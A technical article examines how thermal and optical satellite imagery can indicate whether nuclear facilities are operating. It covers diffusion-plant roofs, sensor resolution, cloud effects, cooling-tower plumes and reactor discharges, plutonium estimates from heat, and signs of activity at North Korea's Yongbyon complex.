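The true error is probably larger than the one Bernstein gives, because the company that supplied the images had resampled them, smoothing the sensor's 120 m pixels onto a finer grid of 28.5 m squares. Bernstein averaged 30 of these squares on each roof, but together they cover less ground than two of the original pixels, so they are far from being 30 separate measurements. He also estimates that the smoothing, together with cooler ground at the edges of the pixels, could have lowered the reading for building 326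 by about 2°C relative to building 333. A small change in the emissivity of one roof could account for the rest. The difference between buildings 333 and 330 also grew, from 0.2 to 2.0°C, even though both were still in use in 1994. Bernstein concludes that he cannot say definitively whether the images show the shutdown.

The table also suggests that it is hard to tell even whether a hall is running. In 1994 building 326 was nearly idle, yet its roof was almost 18°C warmer than the scene around it. If the warmth inside had fallen in proportion to the number of stages running, the roof equation would put its roof about 12°C cooler than building 333's, three times the difference Bernstein found. Operators may have closed the vents or left heaters on, or the sun may have accounted for more of the warming than he assumed. A single daytime image cannot separate these explanations. Bernstein had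 no image of the plant with all its machines off, so he could not show how a hall looks when it is shut down.

Bernstein judges that analysts can "very likely" recognize a working diffusion plant in clear weather for most of the year. This is more convincing for images taken at night or just before dawn, when the sun contributes little heat. But Landsat's visible bands are dark at night, so the analyst must take the outlines of the buildings from a daytime image. Bernstein found about five suitable images of Portsmouth a year. He thought five to ten would be enough, since restarting part of such a plant takes at least several months.

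To compare buildings more reliably, he asks for unsmoothed images taken on calm, dry days and occasional measurements of each roof's emissivity. These measurements require someone on the roof, which is possible at a declared plant but not at a secret one. He therefore recommends thermal images as a supplement to inspections. They could help inspectors decide when to visit and know what to expect, and could reduce the number of visits needed. He also cautions against relying on the images alone because an operator could deliberately alter roof temperatures.

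### A Chinese plant of uncertain status

Fourteen years later, analysts used the same approach on a plant they could not visit. China built a gaseous diffusion plant near Jinkouhe, in Sichuan province, in the mid-1960s and probably began enriching uranium there in 1970. It reportedly stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1987, and some analysts assumed the plant had closed. In Arms Control Wonk's *The Jinkouhe Gaseous Diffusion Plant is hot!* (2015), Catherine Dill of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies examined it using Landsat 8. The two long diffusion halls appeared as white rectangles, warmer than the land around them, which Dill took as a first indication that the plant was still running.

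Dill had other reasons to think so. Zhang had found local press reports of continued operation, and the district was still closed to foreigners. Chinese accounts suggested that all the country's enrichment had moved to centrifuges, but Dill saw no sign at Jinkouhe of the construction or extra traffic that would point to a conversion. She also did not expect a centrifuge plant to show up in Landsat 8 images.

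The bright rectangles in the thermal image are what one would expect from a working plant, but they do not rule out a closed one. Dill had not yet worked out a temperature for the halls, and she had no image of them from a time when the plant was known to be off. The nearly idle building at Portsmouth also shows that a very large roof can be warm by day with little running beneath it. Two simple checks would make the evidence much stronger: a night image, and a comparison with large unheated roofs in the same valley, which would have had the same sun and wind.

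### Thermal satellites, old and new

Thermal satellites differ mainly in pixel size. The table applies the earlier example, a 30 m square roof that is 20°C warmer than its surroundings, to five kinds of sensor.

| Sensor | Pixel width | Rise caused by the roof | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 5 | 120 m | 1.3°C in one pixel | Retired |
| Landsat 7 | 60 m | 5°C in one pixel | Retired |
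| ASTER | 90 m | 2.2°C in one pixel | No longer taking thermal images |
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | 1.8°C in one pixel | In use |
| HotSat-2 and HotSat-3 | 3.5 m | 20°C in about 50 pixels | HotSat-2 in commercial service; HotSat-3 has returned its first images |

Landsat 5's sensor recorded wavelengths from 10.4 to 12.5 micrometers, according to Piksel's *Surface Temperature Satellite Data*, an Indonesian government catalog. Landsat 5's archive is still useful for studying a site's history. Landsat 8 and 9 have coarser thermal pixels than Landsat 7 did, but they divide the thermal range into two bands. Water vapor affects each band differently, which helps analysts correct for the atmosphere. Together, the two satellites pass over a site every eight days, or about 45 times a year. If a quarter of the images are usable, as at Portsmouth, an analyst gets about 11 a year. Landsat 8's thermal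 images come on a 30 m grid, but they are again resampled, and their actual resolution is 100 m.

ASTER is a Japanese instrument on NASA's Terra satellite, launched in December 1999. It had five thermal bands, and differences between bands can give clues to a surface's material and hence its emissivity. NASA switched off the thermal part in January 2025 because the aging satellite was short of power.

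Bernstein suggested ten pixels as a rough minimum for recognizing a working plant. For Landsat 8 that means a roof of 10 hectares, and few buildings are that large. For a 3.5 m sensor it means about 120 square meters, the size of a house. SatVu's HotSats are the first commercial satellites to offer thermal images this sharp. HotSat-1 was launched in June 2023, but its thermal camera failed that December, leaving SatVu without a working satellite for more than two years.

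HotSat-2 followed on 30 March 2026, and the World Meteorological Organization's catalog entry *HOTSAT-2* lists it as operational at an altitude of 512 km. Commercial service began in June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). By 7 December HotSat-3 was also in orbit, and SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) reported its first pictures. SatVu may soon have competition from Hydrosat. *Hydrosat Advances Sovereign Thermal Imaging Offering with Complementary Nyktòs and Osiris Programs* (Faleti, 2026) describes that company's plan to develop high-resolution thermal imaging for government surveillance.

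A HotSat image covers only about 16 square kilometers, so someone has to choose the target first. SatVu's *Thermal Imagery* gives the sensor's range as 3.7 to 5 micrometers at night and 4.5 to 5 by day, probably because reflected sunlight is stronger at the shorter wavelengths. Errors in a roof's emissivity affect the measured temperature less at these mid-wave wavelengths. For a surface near 18°C, each extra degree raises the radiation by about 3.6 percent, compared with about 1.5 percent in Landsat 5's thermal band, so a 5 percent error in emissivity shifts the temperature by about 1.4°C instead of about 3°C. HotSat-2 crosses the equator around noon, when the sun heats roofs strongly, and again around midnight, which is the better time to judge activity indoors.

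HotSat's smaller pixels largely remove the dilution problem, but insulation, emissivity, sun and wind affect its images as they affect Landsat's. WMO's *HotSat Imager* gives the sensitivity of the original camera only as better than 2°C, and a 60°C hall under 10 cm of mineral wool would warm its roof by less than that. SatVu's claim that its images will detect any enclosed equipment that "produces even a moderate thermal signature" is therefore too strong. Vents, doors and cooling equipment may still reveal such a hall, because they can appear as separate warm spots at 3.5 m resolution.

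In SatVu's standard image, zero is the coldest pixel in the scene, so the same roof could look brighter in one image than in another only because the first includes a colder lake. Analysts need calibrated data to compare images over time. UP42, an online marketplace, sells HotSat images as surface brightness temperature, which is the temperature at which a perfect emitter would give off the same radiation. A low-emissivity roof therefore still appears colder than it is.

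SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) presents the first pictures from HotSat-2. One shows the Hermanos Díaz refinery in Cuba on 25 April 2026, two days before the Cuban government announced its first products refined from domestic crude. The announcement supports SatVu's reading that the refinery was running, but the company did not publish the picture until 7 May, when the refinery was already known to be running. Another shows the Gorgon gas plant in Australia at night. SatVu describes the plant as "running at 50% operational capacity" but gives no production records to support that figure. Both sites are much easier to assess in thermal infrared than a roofed hall because much of their hot equipment is in the open.

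### Thermal images and cloud

The HotSats can measure heat by day or night, but they can't see through thick cloud. Some accounts say they can, including Startup Reporter's *NATO's Innovation Fund Just Backed SatVu*, which says the satellites capture heat signatures "day or night, through cloud cover". Cloud droplets absorb the thermal radiation coming up from the ground and the cloud emits its own, so above a thick cloud the sensor measures the temperature of the cloud top. EUMeTrain's *Sources Of Uncertainties In LST Estimation*, a training course for meteorologists, says thermal infrared shows the surface only under a clear sky. *ISLAND* (2023), which proposes a way to fill the resulting gaps in Landsat 8 temperature maps, says cloud severely reduces the number of usable images. Cloud also affects more than 60 percent of the temperature products from MODIS, a NASA instrument that maps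 the whole Earth with much larger pixels, according to the textbook chapter *Fusion of land surface temperature products*.

Cloud also interferes with mid-wave sensors. The WMO's entry for the HotSat camera marks its surface temperature measurements as "cloud sensitive". The any-weather claim appears to be the reporter's own, because SatVu describes its product more carefully. In *High res high confidence real world thermal intelligence*, the company says that its thermal images work by day and night, but it attributes all-weather imaging to radar. It also checks every image for cloud and supplies a map of the affected pixels. SatVu (2026) does claim that HotSat-2 can see through smoke to a burning refinery, which is more plausible because most smoke particles are much smaller than the wavelengths the camera records, while cloud droplets are larger.

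Thin or broken cloud is more likely to mislead an analyst than a solid overcast, which is obvious in the image. If cloud at −20°C fills a fifth of a pixel over an 18°C roof, the pixel's average temperature drops to about 10°C, which hides more than half of the roof's 14°C of extra warmth. A working plant under thin cloud could therefore look idle. *Cloud tolerance of remote-sensing technologies to measure land surface temperature* (2016) found that thermal infrared readings became increasingly too cold as cloud cover grew, while readings from microwave sensors did not. Microwave sensors that measure temperature cannot replace thermal ones at a single site, however, because their pixels are kilometers wide.

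A larger fleet would help where the cloud breaks occasionally. A single HotSat returns to the same place once every few days, according to Startup Reporter, but Payload's *SatVu positions thermal imaging as the missing EO layer* reports a plan for ten satellites and up to 20 passes a day. With that many passes, an analyst could use a gap in the cloud that lasted only an hour or two, although under solid overcast every pass would still record the cloud top.

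## Cooling towers, steam plumes and warm water from reactors

Analysts can tell little about a reactor's power from its roof, because pumps or fans carry nearly all the heat out of the building. If they stopped while the reactor was running, the fuel would melt. A nuclear power station turns about a third of its heat into electricity, but a reactor built only to make plutonium usually turns none of it, since its fuel runs too cool to raise useful steam. Some plutonium reactors generated electricity as a sideline, including the four at Calder Hall in Britain, but they still discarded about three-quarters of their heat. Research reactors discard all of theirs. Ray and Willis note in *Assessing parallel path cooling tower performance via artificial neural networks* that operators can work out a research reactor's power from the flow and temperatures of its cooling water. A satellite analyst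 lacks those measurements and can see only the heat's effects outdoors.

### Where the heat goes

The simplest method is to draw cold water from a river, lake or sea, warm it and return it. The flow required is

flow = heat ÷ (density × heat capacity × temperature rise)

A 25 MWt reactor that warms its cooling water by 10°C needs about 0.6 cubic meters of water per second (25,000,000 W ÷ (1,000 kg/m³ × 4,190 J/kg·°C × 10°C)). If that water returns to a river carrying 20 cubic meters per second and mixes completely, the river warms by only 0.3°C. That is less than Landsat 5 could reliably measure, so an analyst would have to look close to the outfall, before the water mixes. Large reactors are much easier to see. At the same 10°C rise, the 1,200 MWt reactor at Tomsk-7 would need 29 cubic meters per second, which is more than the entire flow of the river in this example.

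A wet cooling tower uses far less water. It sprays the warm water over packing while air flows past, and most of the heat leaves by evaporation. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.4 million joules, nearly 60 times as much as warming it by 10°C, so the 25 MWt reactor would lose only about 10 liters of water per second. Zhang points out that a reactor with wet towers can therefore stand far from any large body of water. In a natural-draft tower, the warm air rises by itself through a tall shell that narrows partway up. Plutonium sites with wet towers generally have this type, including Tomsk-7, Jiuquan, Sellafield and Chapelcross. A mechanical-draft tower is a row of low cells with a fan on top of each.

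Some reactors cool their water in a pond and reuse it, as the P and R reactors at the Savannah River Plant in South Carolina did. Dry coolers use no water and instead blow air across finned tubes that carry the hot coolant, much as a car radiator does. Air holds so little heat that a 25 MWt reactor would need a large bank of fans to move about 2,000 cubic meters of air per second, if the air warmed by 10°C.

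| Route | What a 25 MWt reactor discards | What satellites may see | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| River, lake or sea | 0.6 m³ of water per second, 10°C warmer | A warm patch at the outfall | Rapid mixing, ice |
| Cooling pond | Heat from 5 to 20 hectares of water | A warm pond, or an ice-free one in winter | Ice, sun-warmed water |
| Wet tower | About 10 liters of water per second, as vapor | A white plume and a warm tower mouth | Hot, dry air |
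| Dry cooler | About 2,000 m³ of air per second, 10°C warmer | Warm fan banks, but no plume | Hot weather, coarse thermal pixels |

Analysts can often tell from an image which cooling method a plant uses. A neural network trained on 225 ordinary power stations in *Power Plant Classification from Remote Imaging with Deep Learning* (2021) averaged 87.5 percent accuracy across four types of cooling. Accuracy was highest for stations that use river or sea water, at 99 percent, and lowest for those with mechanical-draft towers, at 70 percent, though the data included only 22 such stations.

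### When a tower's plume is visible

Water vapor is invisible. The white plume consists of droplets, which form when the warm, saturated air from the tower mixes with cooler air outside. Cool air holds much less vapor than warm air, so the mixture may contain more than it can hold, and the excess condenses. Suppose the tower's air leaves at 30°C and mixes with an equal amount of outside air at 5°C and 80 percent humidity. The mixture is at 17.5°C and contains nearly a quarter more vapor than air at that temperature can hold, so a thick plume forms. If the outside air is at 35°C and 20 percent humidity, the mixture contains only a little over half of what it can hold, and no droplets form. The tower may be discarding the same amount of heat in both cases.

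The droplets in a plume evaporate once enough dry air has mixed in. Sobecki, Garrett and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Mechanical Draft Cooling Tower Thermal Emissions from Visual Images*, put their diameter at only 2 to 3 micrometers and say they evaporate almost instantly when the humidity around them drops below 100 percent. Plumes therefore grow and shrink over each day, and are usually longer in winter than in summer. Wind bends and stretches a plume but also mixes in outside air faster, so a strong, dry wind can shorten it.

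Zhang says a plume should always be visible from above at the mouth of a natural-draft tower, because the air cools as it rises inside the shell and droplets form before it leaves. This is reasonable for a large tower under full load, but Couture and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes*, found that hot, dry weather makes tower plumes smaller or fainter. They also studied the thinner plumes from wet scrubbers, which remove sulfur from a coal plant's exhaust. For these plumes, they discarded all images taken at 32°C or above, and those taken at 24°C or above when the humidity was 36 percent or less.

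A missing plume may therefore mean only that the weather kept one from forming. The reactor may also have paused for refueling, or it may be releasing its heat another way, as at Yongbyon after North Korea demolished the cooling tower in 2008. A plume is better evidence, but it does not prove that a reactor is running. Other plants on the site may share the tower, and used fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, at about 6 percent of the reactor's full power initially and less than 1 percent after a day.

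Steam can also come from sources other than cooling towers. Kobayashi (2026), in *Satellite Image Analysis*, observed that steam had been rising periodically since January from steam-generating equipment beside a new reprocessing plant in Gansu, China, and concluded that the plant had probably started operating. Reprocessing needs steam, but so do heating and equipment tests, so the plant could have been either in production or still being commissioned.

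### Corona, Landsat and declared shutdowns

Zhang and von Hippel concluded from Corona film that commercial images with one-meter resolution would show plumes inside the mouths of large natural-draft towers and downwind of them. Zhang's own article reproduces a frame of Tomsk-7 taken on 15 September 1971, when five plutonium reactors were running. The frame shows six towers that probably served the reactor EI-2 and eight that probably served ADE-3. The tower tops are about 30 m across and the film resolved about 1.8 m, so the plumes above them are easy to see.

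That frame proves that plumes can be visible at this resolution, but not how often an analyst would miss one. Both reactors were known to be running, and mid-September is already cool in Siberia. Zhang also reproduces a 30 May 1972 frame of the Chinese site at Jiuquan and points out six towers about 20 m across at the top, but he mentions no plumes. The desert air may have been too dry, the reactor may have been down for refueling, or he may have been interested only in the towers.

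For warm water, Zhang and von Hippel relied on other researchers' detections of reactor discharges in Landsat 5 thermal images. Zhang's best example is Chernobyl. While its reactors were running, warm water covered more than 10 square kilometers of their shared cooling pond. After the accident in 1986, Landsat images showed that the warm flow had stopped, which indicated that all four reactors were off. This is strong evidence because the reactors' actual status was known, but together they produced about 12,800 MWt at full power. In proportion, the warm patch from a 25 MWt reactor would cover about 2 hectares, barely more than one Landsat 5 thermal pixel.

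There is less evidence for smaller discharges. Zhang predicted that Landsat 7 or ASTER could quite likely detect warm water from two Indian reactors at Trombay, on Bombay's harbor. *Remote sensing of thermal plumes at the Savannah River Plant* describes an airborne survey of an American plutonium site in spring 1981. Thermal images from the lower flight showed measurable plumes in the Savannah River, but those taken from 3,500 m were too coarse to analyze accurately. River plumes are narrow, so pixel size matters more for them than for plumes in a pond.

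Zhang and von Hippel claimed that commercial satellites could increase confidence in a state's declaration that it had shut down its plutonium reactors. This is much easier than finding a secret reactor, because the analyst knows where the declared reactor is and how it was cooled, and has old images of it in operation. A single clear plume would cast doubt on the declaration. Suppose a reactor has to run for six weeks to make useful plutonium, a satellite passes every three days, and a third of the passes are cloud-free. That gives about five usable images. If a running tower shows a plume in 60 percent of them, the chance of seeing none is 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent.

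The real chance could be much higher, because hot, dry weather can last for weeks and spoil all five images. An operator who knows the satellite's schedule could also choose to run the reactor in that season. Years of images without a plume, in all kinds of weather, are more convincing, particularly if other evidence supports them. Zhang suggests checking a reactor's cooling or holding pond, because a dry pond is a good sign that the reactor has stayed shut down. But these checks cover only the cooling system that analysts know about, and would miss a new pipe to a river.

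### From heat to plutonium

Splitting one gram of uranium-235 releases slightly less than one megawatt-day of heat. In a reactor fueled with natural uranium, nearly one atom of plutonium forms for each atom that splits, so the reactor makes roughly 1 gram of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat (MWt-day). A 25 MWt reactor would make about 25 grams a day, or 8 kg in 320 days at full power. At 0.7 grams per MWt-day, the average for Zhang's two Soviet reactors, 8 kg would take about 460 days.

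The plutonium estimate can be no better than the estimate of power, and a CIA history, Lowenhaupt's *Somewhere in Siberia*, shows how hard power is to estimate. At a Geneva conference in September 1958, the Soviet Union showed a film about a new atomic power station "somewhere in Siberia". Lowenhaupt and his colleagues recognized it as Tomsk-7, which a U-2 had photographed in 1957 with six cooling towers under construction. The Soviets said that each reactor generated 100 MWe at 22 percent efficiency, which implies about 450 MWt.

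The analysts knew from Soviet technical literature that cooling towers like those in the film each discarded 200 to 220 MW at a coal-fired station in Tomsk. Lowenhaupt counted four towers in the film and took one to be a spare, so he estimated that the other three discarded about 600 MW. The analysts also matched the turbines in the film to a picture in a Russian journal and concluded that the filmed station was about 14 percent efficient. On those figures, the reactor produced 700 MWt, of which 100 became electricity and 600 left through the towers.

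However, the U-2 photographs also showed a discharge line from the main pumphouse. If the operators discharged hot water through it instead of recirculating it, the reactor could run at 1,700 MWt while still releasing 600 MW through the towers and generating 100 MWe of electricity. At 1 gram per MWt-day, the reactor would produce 0.7 kg of plutonium a day with recirculation and 1.7 kg with direct discharge. The analysts could not tell from the towers which was happening, even though they had aerial photographs and pictures of the control room and knew the type of turbine. The film probably showed EI-2, which started up that month. According to Zhang, it averaged about 1,200 MWt over its lifetime, midway between 700 and 1,700 MWt.

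Warm water is similarly ambiguous, because a thermal image shows the temperature at the surface but not how much water is flowing. Water that leaves an outfall 10°C warmer than the river carries 25 MW of heat if the flow is 0.6 cubic meters per second, and 50 MW if the flow is twice that. In January 2017 the monitoring group 38 North saw a plume of water at the cooling outlet of Yongbyon's plutonium reactor and judged that the reactor was very likely running. It could not estimate the power level, Africanews reported.

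The size of the warm patch is little help, because wind and currents keep changing it. The Multispectral Thermal Imager Project's *Thermal Discharge at Power Plants* describes images of the Pilgrim nuclear station in Massachusetts taken by an American research satellite on 3 and 4 June 2000. Some of the warm water was drifting back to the station's intake. Researchers can simulate such movements only if they know the winds and currents at the time.

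A cooling lake may allow a more direct measurement. In *Direct measurement of heat flux from cooling lake thermal imagery*, Garrett, Villa-Aleman and colleagues found in the laboratory that the more heat a water surface loses, the more its temperature varies from spot to spot. The relationship was linear between 400 and 1,800 watts per square meter, and they collected images at two power station lakes to test it outdoors. An analyst could estimate the total heat loss without knowing the flow, by multiplying the heat loss per square meter by the lake's area. But Zhang's range of pond sizes implies that reactor heat adds only about 125 to 500 watts per square meter, mostly below the range of the laboratory tests. The analyst would also have to subtract the heat the lake absorbed from the sun.

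### Plumes compared with metered output

Operators seldom publish the power output of plutonium reactors, but many ordinary power stations have public hourly output records. Couture and colleagues used these records to test whether plumes can measure a station's activity. They worked with Climate TRACE, a coalition that estimates greenhouse gas emissions from individual sources. They matched images from Landsat 8, Europe's Sentinel-2 and Planet's satellites to the output reported at about the same time. They trained machine-learning models on 74 stations with natural-draft towers and 99 with wet scrubbers, in the United States, Europe and Australia. Each test used stations excluded from the model's training data.

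The first task was to decide whether a station was on, meaning running above 5 percent of its capacity. A perfect score is 1, and a model that always outputs "on" gets 0.5. For tower plumes, the models scored 0.93 to 0.96 with Planet or Sentinel-2 images and 0.87 to 0.90 with Landsat. Scores fell to 0.72–0.78 on a separate group of stations, many of them smaller or with a mix of cooling types. Planet's 3 m pixels gave about the same results as Sentinel-2's 10 m pixels, so sharper images would probably add little for towers of this size.

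Estimating the output was harder. From a single Planet or Sentinel-2 image of a tower, the typical error was 20 to 22 percent of the station's capacity. Averaging over 30 days reduced it to 15 percent, or 20 percent for the separate group, compared with 27 percent for always guessing the average. A station running at 60 percent could therefore easily appear to be running at 40 or 80 percent. The models' estimates tended to fall near the middle of the range and to be too low for stations running close to full power, which is how a state that needed plutonium quickly would want to run a reactor.

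The test was also easier than an analyst's job at a secret site. Most of the stations burned coal, and those used for training had a capacity of at least 500 MWe. The researchers discarded images that showed a plume when the station had reported no output for at least an hour, treating the plumes as data errors. Some of those plumes may have been false positives, and an analyst without metered records would have to count them as evidence that the plant was running.

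The models can miss much of a station's output when the assumed source of the plume is not in use. At three Turkish stations with scrubbers, they underestimated output by 30 to 41 percent of capacity, possibly because the operators did not always run the scrubbers. The method covered 1,042 stations, about 3 percent of the world's total, though they included many of the largest. Climate TRACE now updates its figures every month and assumes an average level of output for stations without a usable plume, as Lancellotti, Malof and colleagues (2025) describe in *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE*.

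Sobecki and colleagues studied a single tower in much more detail. It has 12 fan-driven cells and releases 400 to 700 MW of waste heat from a gas-fired power station in the southeastern United States. Eight cameras on the ground photographed the plume from all sides, and software combined the images to measure its volume on 289 occasions. For each measurement, the researchers raised the exhaust air temperature in a simulation until the simulated plume had the same volume, then calculated how much heat the tower was releasing. Their average estimate was within 6 to 12 percent of the true average, depending on which weather data they used.

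Individual estimates were far less reliable. A follow-up paper, *Multi-Modal Machine Learning to Predict the Energy Discharge Levels* (Sobecki, Deschaine and d'Entremont, 2024), reported errors as large as 118 percent. Guessing 550 MW every time would have been wrong by at most about 38 percent, provided the tower stayed within its stated range. The plume's volume varied from about 5,900 to 1.45 million cubic meters, a factor of almost 250, while the heat varied by less than a factor of two. Weather and the difficulty of modeling how 12 neighboring plumes mix with the air account for much of the difference.

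A neural network then brought the estimates much closer to the measured values, raising the share of variation they explained from 36 percent to more than 95 percent. But its inputs included data from the plant, and the researchers had trained it on the same tower. Even the original method used records of which fans were running. An analyst watching a foreign reactor would not have the plant's data or a ring of cameras, and one satellite image shows the plume from only one angle.

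Thermal images offer another way to estimate a tower's heat output, because the air leaving the tower is warmer when it carries more heat. *Operational Cooling Tower Model (CTTool v1.0)* (Aleman and Garrett, 2015) describes software that calculates heat output from the temperature inside a tower's mouth. The software also needs the air temperature, the humidity and the flow of cooling water, which analysts usually have to guess for a foreign site. The weather matters because a tower discards whatever heat the plant puts into it, as ASHRAE's engineering handbook chapter *Cooling Towers* explains, but does so at a higher temperature on a humid day.

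Cooling towers at suspected weapons sites often behaved unlike those at power stations. They ran for long periods with the fans off and warm water still circulating, and seemed to release little heat for their size. Engineers had few measurements of towers operating this way, so the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency funded tests on several towers at Savannah River in 2004 and 2005.

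## Reading activity at Yongbyon

Analysts have had no cooling tower to study at North Korea's Yongbyon complex since 2008, so they look for water running into the Kuryong River, gaps in winter ice, chimney smoke and parked trucks. The complex lies on a bend of the river and handles every stage of plutonium production. Its 5 MWe reactor, which dates from 1986 and produces about 25 MWt, makes the plutonium, and the Radiochemical Laboratory reprocesses the fuel. A newer light-water reactor, designed for 100 MWt, could make more plutonium. Yongbyon also has uranium enrichment buildings, which give off much less heat than the reactors.

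IAEA inspectors were at Yongbyon from November 1994 to December 2002 and again from July 2007 to April 2009, according to the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024). They learned how the older plants worked, so analysts can still interpret discharges from a familiar outfall with some confidence. North Korea began building the light-water reactor in 2010, after the inspectors had left, and no inspector has examined its cooling system. The inspectors' knowledge of the older plants is also becoming outdated. Open Nuclear Network (2026), a Vienna group that surveyed North Korea's nuclear facilities for safety hazards, found that outsiders have little documentation of current stocks, equipment or maintenance.

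The website 38 North, the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, and Beyond Parallel, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, publish analyses of the complex, as does the IAEA. They use many of the same commercial satellites and sometimes cite each other, so two of them may agree only because they looked at the same image.

### The 5 MWe reactor

Carbon dioxide carries heat from the reactor's core to heat exchangers, where it produces steam for a turbine. Until 2008 the leftover heat went to the cooling tower, whose plume was the main sign that the reactor was running. Now pumps draw in river water, which absorbs the heat and returns to the river a little way downstream. Optical images can show water churning at the outfall, which proves that the pumps are on. But operators can run the pumps without the reactor, so analysts also need evidence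 of heat.

Beyond Parallel's *Thermal Imagery Analysis of Continued Activity at Yongbyon* examined Landsat images from 27 January and 4 February 2022, when the river had frozen over. A semicircle of open water at the reactor's outfall was up to 3°C warmer than the river around it. The opening was the same size on both dates, although the second day was 3.5°C colder. Heat left in the fuel after a shutdown can't explain the warm water. A day after stopping, a 25 MWt reactor gives off less than 0.25 MW, which would warm 0.6 cubic meters of water per second by only 0.1°C. Beyond Parallel's conclusion that the reactor was running is therefore convincing.

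Two winters later, analysts had sharper thermal images from HotSat-1, which 38 North's *North Korea's Pursuit of an ELWR* (experimental light-water reactor) combined with optical images. At the 5 MWe reactor, 38 North found that the reactor building and turbine hall were warm, steam was rising from the turbine hall, and a plume of warm water was coming from the outfall. A night image from 6 December 2023 showed the plume clearly.

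Three signs that the reactor is running are much stronger evidence than one if they are independent. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that the reactor is running, and each sign is four times as likely if it is running as if it is off. One sign raises the probability to 80 percent, and three independent signs raise it to more than 98 percent. But melted ice, vapor over the outfall and a warm patch in a thermal image all come from the same stream of water, so together they count for little more than one sign. Steam from the turbine hall is more independent because it shows heat at a different point in the system.

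Analysts also have to explain why the water sometimes stops. Between August 2023 and August 2024 the IAEA observed eleven shutdowns of a few days each, and one of up to 26 days in late September and early October 2023. It judged these consistent with earlier operating cycles. Analysts cannot tell a repair from a refueling by the outfall alone. In May 2024 38 North saw that the water had stopped and thought the reactor was probably being refueled. According to *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (Burkhard and Bridges 2025), the IAEA later put the refueling shutdown in August and the start of a new cycle in mid-October. The later stop lasted long enough for operators to replace the fuel, so the IAEA's date is more plausible.

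The new cycle was the reactor's seventh. On 5 December 2025 Burkhard and Bridges, of the Institute for Science and International Security, saw hot water at the outfall and steam over the turbine building. The reactor had kept running earlier that year while workers resealed or replaced its roof. On 18 November 2026 the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said that the reactor was probably still in its seventh cycle, according to AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026). By then the cycle had lasted about 25 months, so at 38 North's figure of up to 6 kg of plutonium a year, the fuel would contain at most about 12 kg.

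In spring 2026 Grossi also told reporters in Seoul that the agency had confirmed a "rapid increase" in the reactor's operations (The Express Tribune, 2026). Outsiders will find this increase hard to check from the reactor's outflow and steam.

### Trucks between the reactor and the laboratory

Used fuel goes first to a storage building beside the reactor, where it becomes less radioactive over several months. It then has to travel by road to a reception building at the laboratory. A truck on that route could mean that reprocessing is about to begin, or it could be carrying chemicals, waste or building materials.

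38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center*, an update based on pictures from December 2024, lists vehicles near the reactor among the main signs of activity there. In late September 2024, during the refueling shutdown, workers had dug up ground near the fuel storage building and opened what may have been three vault covers. They had closed them by mid-November. The timing suggests a connection with the fuel, but 38 North said the purpose was unclear. Its pictures from 24 December show a cargo truck on the access road to the laboratory's reception building.

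Vehicles then appeared regularly at the reception building in spring 2025, according to *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center*, a November 2025 update in the same 38 North series. The update reported no activity there in the autumn. Burkhard and Bridges, by contrast, saw a truck or container outside on 24 November and a truck in the open doorway on 8 December. Their pictures are later, so the accounts need not conflict. An empty parking area in a few pictures is also weak evidence that nothing moved. If a truck stands outside for one hour of a ten-hour working day, and a satellite takes one clear picture each day at a random working hour, each picture has a 10 percent chance of showing the truck. Analysts would then miss ten straight days of deliveries about a third of the time.

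Traffic is a weaker clue here than at the American PUREX plant, because Yongbyon's single small reactor needs far fewer fuel shipments and construction brings in many other vehicles. In October and November 2025, 38 North saw a large mobile crane beside an unfinished 50 MWe reactor near the laboratory. The crane was probably there to demolish the main hall, since earlier pictures showed the rest of the building disappearing over several months. An analyst with only one picture might have thought that North Korea was installing heavy equipment. 38 North also saw new docking bays outside the 5 MWe reactor's shipping area, which could be for fuel shipments, but it could not tell what they were for.

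The order of events is better evidence of reprocessing than any single truck sighting. The reactor stopped for refueling in August 2024, a truck appeared near the reception building in December, the laboratory's steam plant began sustained operation in late January, and vehicles came regularly in spring. This is roughly the order one would expect if operators had removed a load of fuel, let it cool and then reprocessed it.

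### Smoke at the reprocessing laboratory

The laboratory gets its steam from a coal-burning plant just to the south, and smoke from that plant's stack is the usual sign of reprocessing. If the coal heap grows and then shrinks, the plant has probably been burning coal even if no satellite image shows smoke, but neither sign shows what the steam is for.

Burkhard and Bridges describe two uses of steam in reprocessing. Early in a campaign, it helps strip volatile radioactive elements from the material. After the separation, it provides heat to reduce the volume of the liquid waste and solidify it. Smoke can therefore continue after operators have finished separating plutonium, or appear when they are only treating waste from an earlier campaign.

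In 2023 the steam plant ran intermittently from late June to late August, which the IAEA judged consistent with waste treatment or maintenance. In March the agency had also seen that the soil over a nearby radioactive waste store was gone, leaving the tanks exposed. North Korea later built three concrete pads there. These changes make waste treatment more plausible, but the images do not show waste moving between the store and the laboratory.

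How long the plant runs is often the best guide. The IAEA had reported an even shorter run in 2018, from late April to early May, according to Arab News. After a renovation that included new or refurbished boilers, smoke appeared again on 3 December 2024. The smoke was only occasional, so 38 North concluded that no campaign was under way. The operators may have been testing the boilers, since the IAEA dated the start of the next campaign to late January 2025.

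The evidence for the 2025 campaign is better. The IAEA cited steam generation and occasional chemical deliveries, and it saw signs of reprocessing until September. 38 North saw smoke throughout the spring but reported that it stopped sometime after June, and gaps in its imagery prevented a more exact date. The operators could have continued work that needed little steam until September, or 38 North could have missed later smoke. Burkhard and Bridges also report that the smoke stopped after June, but they cite 38 North, so there is only one observation. By March 2026 the IAEA was saying that the laboratory had operated from January to September 2025, according to India Strategic (2026). Financial News (2026) reported that Grossi said North Korea had reprocessed used fuel during that time.

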